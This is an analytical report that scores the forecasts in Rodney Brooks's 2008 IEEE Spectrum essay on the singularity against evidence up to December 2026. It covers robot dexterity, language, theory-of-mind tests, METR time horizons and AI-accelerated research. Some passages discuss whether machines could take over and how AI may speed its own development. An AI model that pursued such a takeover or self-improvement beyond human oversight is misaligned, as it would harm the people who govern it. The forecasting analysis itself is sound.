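# Rodney Brooks's 2008 Essay "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot": Its Forecasts Scored

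## The 2008 essay and the claims in it that can be checked

*I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot* is a four-page essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the future of machine intelligence. It appeared in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, in a special report on the singularity, a hypothetical time when machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Brooks expected machines to become intelligent gradually while people took machine technology into their own bodies, and he did not think any single event would mark the change.

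Brooks grew up in Australia and directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT until 2007. According to Baker (2008), in *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums*, he helped turn robotics away from top-down programming in the late 1980s. That approach worked only where engineers controlled the robot's surroundings, so he favoured designs modelled on living things, which could cope with change. iRobot, which he co-founded, sells the Roomba vacuum cleaner and had sold more than 2.5 million home robots by September 2007, according to Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*. Brooks also argued early for robots in human form, and Anthony Jules, who later founded the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI with him, told the Deccan Herald that the present craze for humanoids is "kind of his fault".

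The essay is behind a paywall, as Brooks notes in *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*. The essay's wording below comes from Andy Ross's *The Singularity* (2008), a free abridgement of much of the issue in which the essay appeared. Ross trimmed sentences and dropped paragraphs. Some of the main phrases also appear elsewhere. The published abstract has the technological "big bang" that Brooks did not expect, and Nanowerk's announcement of the issue, *The singularity* (2008), has the line about machines and people growing more alike. For the sentences that give dates, this report relies on the abridgement alone.

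### What "singularity" meant in 2008

*Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue, describes what believers in the singularity expected to happen. Engineers would build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence. That computer would produce a smarter one, which would do the same, and each generation would take weeks or days instead of years or decades. All this intelligence would set off explosive economic growth, and nobody could predict what life would be like past a certain point. Some believers added that people would escape death by uploading their minds into computers, an idea Zorpette dismissed.

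The singularity story depends on a feedback loop that Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, described in 1993 in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He reasoned that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include making still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), a sceptical piece in the same issue as Brooks's essay, summarised the reasoning as taking exponential technological growth and working it through to its logical conclusion.

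A looser definition also matters for judging Brooks. At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, he read out the definition used by the conference's host, the Singularity Institute: "the technological creation of a smarter than human intelligence". The blogger goatchurch (2007) wrote down the passage in *The Panasonic Professor*. This definition doesn't mention speed, and Brooks did not dispute it. He told the audience that he was talking about "when", not "if". But he disagreed with the suddenness in Vinge's version. He called the talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and the essay repeats the phrase nearly word for word. One could object that a change spread over decades, with no break in it, is not a singularity, and that Brooks kept the word after removing most of its meaning.

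The report reached a large professional readership. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) gives the magazine's circulation as more than 385,000. He says two essays were in favour (Vinge's and one by the economist Robin Hanson), some contributors opposed all talk of a singularity, and others, including Brooks, thought it "enormously premature". He adds that almost all the contributors put a machine equal to the human brain centuries away at the earliest. That does not fit Brooks, whose only "not before" date was 2030.

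### People as machines

The essay begins, "I am a machine. So are you," and Brooks means it literally. He describes a person as billions of biomolecules interacting under rules that derive from physics and chemistry. If that is right and researchers learn the rules governing the brain, they could in principle replicate them in silicon and steel. Brooks believed the result would have human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness.

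Brooks had been saying this for years. O'Reilly's chapter "Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks", a critique of his 2002 book, quotes a blunter version, in which people differ from his walking robot Genghis in quantity "but not in quality". The complaint about mere assertion also has some force against the essay, at least in its abridged form, which states the premise without arguing for it.

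The same issue also carried objections to the second "if." The science writer John Horgan, whose article Ross also abridged, quoted the neuroscientist Eric Kandel saying that nobody has "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. The neurobiologist Steven Rose rejected the idea that a psyche consists of algorithms that someone could move to another material, because the processing that makes a self evolved in a flesh-and-blood primate. Kandel's remark is about how much people know, so it bears mainly on the timetable, whereas Rose objected to the principle. Brooks could partly answer Rose, because his early robotic insects had taught him that AI systems need to be coupled to bodies.

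The premise is of little use for scoring the forecasts because it implies only that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general range of human mental abilities) is possible. Someone can fully accept it and expect AGI in either 2040 or 2400, so the forecasts need further support.

### From the premise to the forecasts

Brooks writes that some researchers think an AGI would improve itself until its understanding far surpassed ours, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his colleagues think this will happen within two or three decades. Some foresee a paradise of uploaded minds, and others foresee a war with machines. Brooks finds their arguments plausible but says that doesn't make them certain.

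His own account starts from the "mildly intelligent" systems of 2008. Ordinary economic and social forces push companies to build and sell better ones, generation after generation, and eventually some machines have "cognition and consciousness recognizably similar to our own". This is stricter than the usual definition of AGI because it requires consciousness as well as ability. Brooks strongly suspects that such machines will not exist before 2030. Meanwhile, people change too, adding sensory devices and prosthetics to their bodies.

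Brooks writes that growing computer power has made many problems easier, but that fundamental breakthroughs are still missing. He argues that any true AGI would need four abilities that children have: recognizing objects, using language, handling things and understanding other people. He picked these because they may have been the foundation on which higher human intelligence evolved. He adds that some essential part of intelligence may not lend itself to computation, in which case researchers would need a new conceptual framework. He therefore says that a machine with the four abilities may take 10 years to create, or 100.

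Brooks turns last to the question of a takeover. He doubts that machines will seize control, because by then there will be no purely biological "us" to seize it from. He had already made this argument in *People are Morphing into Machines* (Brooks, 2000), citing cochlear implants, early retina chips and a colleague's robotic legs as evidence. His 2002 book also makes it, in a passage that the lecture slides *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* reproduce, but that passage emphasizes people redesigning their own bodies and genomes.

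Several striking lines in the essay are not forecasts and do not belong in a scoring table. Brooks writes that he dreams of building a robot whose owners would hesitate to turn it off because doing so would feel to them like "extinguishing a life". This is an ambition for his own laboratory, and he gives no date and does not claim that anyone will achieve it. He had reasons to think it within reach. Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, contrasts how people treat a dog with how they treat objects, and presents his laboratory's expressive robot Kismet as an exception. In the 2007 talk, as Lamis reports, he said that owners of home robots project onto them things the machines "don't really deserve from a rational point of view". In the essay, Brooks also wonders whether an AGI might already exist unnoticed on Google's servers (he had asked Peter Norvig of Google, who had seen nothing of the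 kind) and suggests that people and robots might one day share parts.

### Seven claims and their tests

Seven of the essay's claims can be checked. Brooks gave a year or a span of years for three of them, and in most cases the test has to be more precise than his wording. The fifth, the merger claim, is that people will take machine technology into their bodies before any standalone superhuman intelligence exists. Such an intelligence would be a machine that outperforms people in general and is not part of a human body or brain.

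| Claim | Date | Observable test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine intelligence arrives over "a period, not an event" | None | How long machines take to pass from below human level to above it in most mental work | One system makes that jump in days or weeks and transforms the world |
| 2. AGI probably does not arrive before 2030 | 1 January 2030 | A machine with the general range of human abilities, and with cognition and consciousness recognizably like ours | Such a machine before that date |
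| 3. A machine with the four child-level abilities takes 10 years, or 100 | June 2018 to June 2108 | One machine with all four abilities | Such a machine before June 2018, or none by June 2108 |
| 4. Humanoid robots have agile legs and dexterous arms and hands | Mid-century, taken as the end of 2050 | Humanoids that walk over ordinary ground and handle unfamiliar objects outside staged demonstrations | No such robots by then |
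| 5. People merge with machines before a standalone superhuman intelligence exists | None; an order of events | Which comes first | Standalone superhuman intelligence while the machine parts in people are still mostly medical |
| 6. Machines do not take over, because people stay a step ahead by adopting the same technology | None; "always" | Whether people with built-in technology outdo the best standalone machines | Machines take control, or pull ahead of people |
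| 7. AGI needs fundamental breakthroughs, perhaps a framework other than computation | None | Whether machines reach the four abilities through ideas unknown in 2008, and whether they do it on ordinary computers | Methods of 2008 on faster hardware are enough; for the second half, ordinary computation is enough |

The first test is generous to Brooks because its opposing case is the "hard takeoff" that Vinge described in the same issue, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo. In a hard takeoff, one experiment finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. A two-year change would therefore count as a period, though many people living through it might call it an event. Brooks didn't say how long a period must last, so any stricter threshold would be someone else's.

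Claim 2 has a different weakness, the lack of an agreed test for consciousness. A defender of the forecast could accept that a machine had every human ability in 2029 and still deny that AGI had arrived. In the special report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description of what was going on in it. They wrote that no program came close to doing this. Chatbots now can, but people still argue about whether they are conscious. It is better to score ability and consciousness separately.

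The merger claim depends on what counts as merging. The table counts only technology that healthy people adopt to gain an advantage. Brooks plainly had this sort of technology in mind, since in 2000 he expected schools to need a ban "fairly soon" on switched-on neural internet implants in college entrance tests, and expected such implants to become virtually mandatory not long after. If cochlear implants counted, the forecast would have been true before he wrote it, because thousands of people had them by 2000. Brooks wrote only that a merger was "more likely" to come first, so a single outcome cannot refute his forecast, though it can count heavily against him as a forecaster.

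Claim 6 combines an outcome with a reason, and the reason needs its own score. If machines never take over because engineers control them well, or because the machines never develop that goal, Brooks's forecast would be right about the outcome but wrong about the reason. His reason also depends on claim 5, since people would not be a step ahead in the way he describes unless they had taken the technology into "our own heads and bodies."

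Claim 7 combines a firm statement (breakthroughs are needed) with a "what if" about computation. The second half is compatible with the essay's opening, despite a slight tension, because Brooks says that people are machines, not that they are computers. Zorpette's introduction does call the brain a computer, though a very powerful and very odd one. In his closing essay, Vinge conceded that the objection about computation "could be a showstopper" if researchers are profoundly wrong about the nature of thought, but he added that research towards the singularity covers much more than formal computation.

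### Four verdicts and a ninety-year window

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is "borne out so far" if events up to December 2026 agree with it and could have gone the other way. It is "contradicted so far" if events have gone the way it ruled out. It is "still open" if its deadline or the deciding event is still to come and the evidence does not yet settle it. It is "too vague to score" if two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether Brooks was right.

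The words "so far" are needed because the claims can fail at different times. Claim 2 will fail if an AGI appears by the end of 2029, and it can't fail after that. Claim 4 can't fail until mid-century, but a good enough robot could confirm it at any time before then.

Claim 3 is the hardest to check. Read as a window, it puts the machine's arrival between June 2018 and June 2108. It would have failed if somebody had built the machine before June 2018, but nothing that happens between then and June 2108 can count against it. Forecasters who expected the machine in 2020, 2060 and 2105 could all have agreed with the claim while disagreeing about nearly everything a government or a company would want to know. Even reading it as a window is charitable, since "may take 10 years, or it may take 100" does not strictly exclude 5 or 200.

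Brooks could be far more exact than this. In the 2007 talk, Lamis reports, he gave a formula for the storage in a $400 iPod, which started at 10 gigabytes in 2003 and doubled every year. For 2020 that gives 10 × 2¹⁷ gigabytes, or about 1.3 million, which he thought was enough for every film ever made. No $400 music player of 2020 came close, so the forecast was wrong, and a price list is enough to check it. A decade after the essay, Brooks adopted this style for good, with a list of predictions that had explicit dates up to 2050.

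A ninety-year window may still have been the honest answer in 2008, because Brooks thought the field lacked fundamental ideas, and nobody can predict when a new idea will come. But a forecaster who admits to not knowing the date deserves little credit if it falls within the range. Before 2108, observers can check how far machines have come on each of the four abilities separately.

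## Machines against four abilities of young children

Brooks was measuring robots against children before he wrote the 2008 essay. *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, Spinney's profile from about 2005, gives his goals as the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. The 2008 essay added the language of a 4-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. In July 2018 Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, set the same four goals again, but he asked for much more under each and refused to let a test decide whether a machine had met them.

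His reason was that performance differs from competence. Performance is doing well on a particular task or test, and competence is the general ability that such success would imply in a person. During a talk, Brooks once showed a two-year-old girl one of his keys and asked what it was. She had never seen that key, but she answered "a key." Anyone watching could infer that she would recognize other keys in other places. The same inference is unsafe for a program, which may recognize one set of keys and fail on the next.

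Brooks therefore wanted a machine to be judged by well-informed people who had spent a long time with it and with children of the right age. Developers can't game this test as easily as an exam, but it is very hard to score, since two judges could watch the same machine for a month and still disagree. That puts the 2018 wording close to "too vague to score". Brooks wrote it more than four years before ChatGPT was released, so he was not trying to get around the success of language models.

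| Ability | Asked for in 2008 | Added in 2018 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a 2-year-old | Recognize unfamiliar shoes as shoes | Learn "giraffe" for good from one drawing, toy or glimpse; see that a rock could serve as a seat | 2008: reached. 2018: partly |
| Language of a 4-year-old | Dialogue with accents, noise, idioms and broken sentences | Turn-taking among several speakers, using gaze and tone of voice | 2008: reached. 2018: not shown |
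| Dexterity of a 6-year-old | Tie shoelaces, pick a playing card off a table, handle unseen objects in a bag | Dress, use chopsticks, cut vegetables and pick up a cat, in new places with new objects | 2008: partly. 2018: not reached |
| Social understanding of an 8-year-old | Know that the mother still believes the chocolate is in the drawer | Infer what people want from what they do, and help them, in daily life | 2008: reached in written stories. 2018: not shown |

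### Shoes and giraffes

In 2008 Brooks wrote that the best vision systems still made mistakes no child makes. Machines have since passed his test of recognising unfamiliar shoes. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that learned from pictures on the web and their captions. It sorted the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, about as accurately as an earlier network called ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples from which ResNet-50 had learned. CLIP's training pictures surely included many shoes, but a two-year-old has also seen many at home, and Brooks's test requires only recognising unfamiliar shoes, not an unfamiliar kind of object.

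The giraffe example is harder. After seeing a single drawing or stuffed toy of a giraffe, a child recognizes giraffes in any form from then on. A current chatbot shown one picture of an invented creature will often recognize it in later pictures in the same conversation, but the difficulty is remembering it after the conversation ends. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that language models still need something beyond the text they are working on, such as an episodic memory and probably continuous updating. This is a weakness of memory more than of sight, but it counts under the 2018 wording.

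Robots also have trouble with new objects. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), the roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, said that a robot's model now starts with general knowledge of objects such as teapots, learned from text and images. Yet a robot that handles one sock well may fail with a different sock, on a different table or in different light. Holson did not separate failures of seeing from failures of gripping, so his remark doesn't show whether robots have trouble seeing new objects.

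### Several people talking

By 2018 Brooks credited deep learning with picking out speech in noisy places. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, released in 2022 after training on 680,000 hours of audio, came within a fraction of a percentage point of the error rate of human transcribers on 25 recordings. Chatbots routinely handle the rest of the 2008 list (idioms, half-finished sentences, working out what a non-native speaker meant), so machines now satisfy its wording. Brooks has written that language models turned out more proficient than anyone expected so soon.

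The 2018 wording describes a different situation, in which a child is with three or four people who are talking. She can tell from their gaze and tone that a remark is for her, even when nobody uses her name. She knows when she is interrupting, and she can shout, whisper and sing, usually at the right moment. Accurate transcription is a small part of this, and a voice assistant without a camera can't follow anyone's gaze.

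In 2018 Brooks also asked that the machine keep track of the context of many minutes of conversation, which current models do easily. In his scorecard he now wants conversational agents to keep context over the long term, and admits that he was too optimistic about when they would do so. Group conversation is the real gap, and the fair verdict there is "not shown", which is weaker than "failed".

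### The chocolate in the drawer

Psychologists have a standard test for the last of the four abilities, called a false-belief task. A child sees her mother put a chocolate bar in a drawer and leave, then sees her brother take it. The child passes if she knows that her mother still believes the chocolate is in the drawer. Brooks used this test in both 2008 and 2018.

Language models do well on written versions of the false-belief test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave eleven models 40 newly written tasks. Each task had one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of a 6-year-old in earlier studies. The older GPT-3.5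 solved 20%.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 why such controls matter. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer, although she could see the popcorn. It had apparently learned how such stories usually end, which is performance without competence. GPT-4 mostly avoided this mistake in Kosinski's true-belief stories, so the objection is much weaker against later models than against GPT-3.5.

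Even so, a score on 40 written stories is little evidence about whether a machine has the abilities Brooks described, because the writer has already decided which facts matter and put them in order. Brooks's child has to notice the drawer, the mother's departure and the brother for herself, and in 2008 Brooks stressed that this takes perception across many domains. His 2018 version also covers how people point things out to strangers and leave unsaid what the other person can already see.

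### Brooks's case against learning dexterity from video

Of the four abilities, Brooks has argued most about dexterity, which also has the newest evidence. In September 2025, he criticized companies such as Figure and Tesla in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* for training humanoid robots on video of people doing chores. The companies reason that because learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing, it should work for dexterity too.

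Brooks thinks the analogy leaves out what engineers did before the learning started. For speech, they cut the raw sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a human listener needs. For images, they used convolutional networks, which imitate part of the visual cortex and treat a cat in the corner of a picture like a cat in the middle. For language, they broke text into about 50,000 word pieces and turned each piece into a long list of numbers. In all three cases, people already had ways to record and transmit the signal. Nobody has such a technology for touch, so Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data.

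He cites work from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show the importance of touch. In one video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

One reader objected in the comments that a person who has always relied on touch will struggle without it, while a machine could learn the same task from other signals. This is a good objection to the match video, and Brooks partly conceded it. He replied that he had no quarrel with other sensors, only with the promise that ordinary cameras would be enough. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered with an example from his 2008 list,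 saying that she could not reach into a bag, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one, and that factory workers do such things all the time.

Brooks also thinks the companies' systems are learning the wrong thing. They learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's current action. People often seem to follow a plan instead, using touch to adjust how they carry it out. He bases this suggestion on experience and some of the research on touch, and it is the least developed part of his case.

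His third argument is about legs. A walking humanoid stays upright by pumping energy into its motors whenever it wobbles, and if it falls, its metal limbs can hit somebody hard. Small robots seem harmless, but doubling every length makes a robot eight times as heavy, and Brooks expects the energy used for balancing to rise at least as much. In a fall, gravity alone supplies sixteen times the energy, because the heavier body also starts from twice the height. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

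### Eleven chores out of fifteen

The strongest reply came within three months, when robots did the chores in a challenge that Brooks's essay had cited. Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* lists fifteen household tasks, with bronze, silver and gold medals. Holson chose tasks that he thought would need force sensing, better fingers or other new techniques, and he expected that robots would need a year or more to do the hardest.

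Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the robot-learning start-up's attempts at a set of everyday manual tasks. For each task, people steered the robot through the motions many times, and the company then trained its general robot model further to imitate them, in most cases with under nine hours of data. The robots opened and went through a self-closing door, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. The average success rate was 52%, and on average the robots got 72% of the way through a task. A comparison model without earlier training on other robot data completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through.

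According to Scientific American, the company completed 11 of the 15 tasks. Its robots had no force sensors and instead used wrist cameras to judge force by how things bent or squashed, for example how far a knife sank into the bread. In the newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson lists his reasons for expecting failure and concludes, "I was wrong on all those counts".

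Brooks had told a commenter that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks", and this was wrong for most of the tasks on Holson's list. Of the two that Brooks's essay had singled out, the robot cleaned peanut butter off its own gripper but could not hang a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. But Brooks's main targets were companies that hoped to train human-like hands from video of people, whereas Physical Intelligence used demonstrations on its own robots, which have simple pincers. The robot also succeeded only about half the time, and a product would have to be far more reliable. Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

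Figure moved in the direction Brooks had recommended. Its Helix 02 system, announced early in 2026, uses touch sensors and palm cameras. The company showed a robot working by itself for four minutes, performing 61 actions that combined walking and handling things.

Robots have made real progress on flexible objects since Brooks's 2008 list. In 2024, ALOHA Unleashed, a two-armed Google DeepMind system, learned to tie shoelaces from thousands of demonstrations. For thin objects, *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a hand from the Chinese company Agilink that learned from a master embroiderer to split silk strands, thread a needle and stitch. This is finer work than lifting a playing card, but it is one craft with one set of materials. Brooks wrote in 2008 that a robot could do at most one of his examples, with one very particular object.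 Robots can now do several of them, but being limited to particular objects is still a problem.

Machines fail most clearly at the bag task, where cameras can't help. When Scientific American asked Holson how a robot might find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knows yet. Brooks noted in the January scorecard that no humanoid company had shown a hand grasping something out of sight or handling several small things at once.

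The 2018 wording is further from being met, because it requires all of this in a new place with new objects. Researchers are only now building ways to measure that. Le Fil Robotique's *Evo-DexBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 30 tasks in six families that tests whether a skill carries over to related tasks after very few demonstrations. It runs in simulation, with a model of a hand that has 123 touch sensors. Hardware is also a limit. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes IEEE Spectrum's judgement that hands packed into human form are, for now, good only for research and demonstrations. They tend to be fragile, expensive or both. Makers are trying to improve them. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) counts more than 200 companies working on robots and related systems at Shanghai's main AI conference in July, up from just over 80 a year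 earlier. The organizers gave dexterous hands their own product category for the first time.

### Humanoids by the middle of the century

Claim 3 is still open, since nobody had built a machine with all four abilities by June 2018. By the 2008 wording, machines have two of the abilities and the written half of a third ability, and dexterity is the main obstacle.

Claim 4, that humanoids will have agile legs and dexterous arms and hands by mid-century, is also still open. The legs are well advanced, but the arms and hands are less so. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, had more than 2,000 robots in 50 events, and Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, writes that robots now outrun people. He found the more mundane events more informative about how such machines will help anyone. HumanoidMegaHub, a trade site, reports that more than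 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026. It attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot can work without being good with its hands.

The 2008 claim did not mention safety near people. A commenter writing for the robot maker Agility Robotics told Brooks that factories can keep humanoids in separate work areas for now. The commenter said a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its area was conservative, and Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not.

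Brooks is now more pessimistic about humanoids than he was in 2008. In 2025 he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace human workers within decades, and he predicted that within fifteen years robots with wheels and pincers would be called humanoids. This is compatible with claim 4, since replacing workers is harder than what the claim requires and 2050 is still some way off. But the events of 2026 fit his 2008 forecast better than his 2025 pessimism.

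### New ideas or faster computers

The psychologist Steven Pinker shared Brooks's view that fundamental breakthroughs were needed, the first half of claim 7. He wrote in the same 2008 special report as Zorpette and Horgan that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust". The roboticist Hans Moravec held the opposing view and had projected in 1988 that computers would have enough power for roughly human performance by 2010.

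Object recognition is the awkward case for Brooks. According to the history in his January scorecard, the artificial neurons in today's networks date from between 1943 and 1960, convolutional networks from 1979, and backpropagation, the method for training them, from about 1970 to 1982, so researchers had all of these in 2008. When deep learning overtook other approaches to vision in 2012, the networks had about 12 layers instead of two or three, ran on faster chips, and were trained on far more labelled pictures. In slides from about 2008, Brooks had listed computing power and the web's "massive data sets" among the forces that would drive robotics. He put the growth in computing per dollar at a factor of 1.45 a year, which compounds to a factor of about 800 over the eighteen years to 2026.

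Language is a better case for him. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better methods and more computing, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, but that growth in computing contributed even more to the overall improvement.

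Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that methods that exploit more computing generally beat methods that build in human knowledge. Brooks replied within a week, and in his 2025 essay he extended the reply, arguing that people had put a great deal of knowledge into the successful systems when they prepared the data. That is true, but much of this preparation was old by 2008, so it does not show that the field needed breakthroughs after that date.

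The first half of the claim has held up so far, though narrowly and mainly because of the transformer. Someone who considers the transformer good engineering rather than a fundamental breakthrough could reasonably call this half too vague to score. The robot results add a third factor, data, that the 2008 claim left out. Physical Intelligence's comparison model failed because it lacked robot data, not because it needed a faster computer or a cleverer design.

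The second half, about computation, is still unresolved, though the evidence so far weighs somewhat against Brooks. He has continued to raise the question, including in a magazine column from 2021 or 2022 on whether computation is the right way to think about cognition. But every gain described in this section came from ordinary digital computers. Where machines still fall short, Brooks proposes better touch sensors, ways of recording touch, and systems that learn plans as well as reactions. He suggests that such a plan might be a finite state machine, one of the oldest ideas in computing.

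## Gradual arrival, the year 2030 and the merger of people with machines

Brooks's phrase "a period, not an event" means that the change won't be sudden. He doesn't say how fast it will be, although his description of AGIs emerging "gradually and symbiotically with our society" hardly suggests a rapid change. A change can be fast without being sudden. For example, an ability that doubles every few months grows very fast but may not jump in any single month.

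### Fast progress in many steps

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the pace with what it calls the time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Those two figures alone would give a doubling time nearer four months, but the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks.

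Many models contributed to this rise. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) wrote that the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. He had thought the horizon could reach eight hours by then because companies were training much larger models, but he saw no very large jumps.

A bigger step came early in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) compared two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart and put their horizons at about 5 and 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the second ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true step could have been very small or very large. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her January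 guess, though it was measured on different tasks. She had mostly extended the existing trend, which would not have worked if progress had departed sharply from that trend.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

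Progress looks more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. This is the best evidence for a sudden change, although a score can stay near zero while the underlying abilities improve, then climb quickly once models can complete whole problems. Eight months is also far longer than the days or weeks in the test for claim 1.

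There is also a dispute about whether such tests exaggerate the pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates of task length based on METR's chart with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models managed in practice, and 41 times as long for Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implies. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Models are also weak at judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

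If Naam is right, the change is slower than the charts suggest, which supports Brooks's forecast. If METR's trend carries over to ordinary work, the change is very fast but still arrives through a series of models. Either way, Claim 1 has held up so far.

### The feedback loop has started

There is now some evidence for Vinge's feedback loop, in which machines help build better machines. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

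Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy also affects how sudden the change looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looks only at public models could see a steady rate of progress with one step up, while including the company's internal models shows an acceleration. A change that the company's staff watched for months may therefore seem like a single event to the public.

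A jump by one system from below human level to well above it within days or weeks would refute claim 1, but hardly anyone quoted here forecasts one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Even this forecast allows many months for the change, so the change would still count as a period.

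In physics, a singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, objected to calling a period of time a singularity for that reason in the 2008 special report. The looser meaning, a time beyond which nobody can predict, covers too much, since people also couldn't foresee the effects of mass literacy and can't predict next year's stock market.

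A defender can answer that investors know something about long-run returns, whereas Vinge's singularity would leave people with no such guide. This reasonably defends Vinge's use of the word, but not Brooks's. The objection affects only the label, though, because claim 1 would be tested the same way if Brooks had never used the term.

### Three years left for the 2030 forecast

Claim 2, that AGI probably will not arrive before 2030, is still open, with a little over three years left. Judging by what AI systems can now do, the forecast looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2008.

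The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, found the proof. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. The work is superhuman, since mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years.

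However, this superhuman work is in one field, where a computer can check the answer. Brooks's AGI would need the general range of human abilities. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Young children still beat machines at some tasks, especially tasks done with their hands.

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI's success in mathematics will spread to other fields. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons that automated AI research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. The weak point is the step from mathematics to AI research, because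 choosing a good research direction requires judgment that nobody can check automatically.

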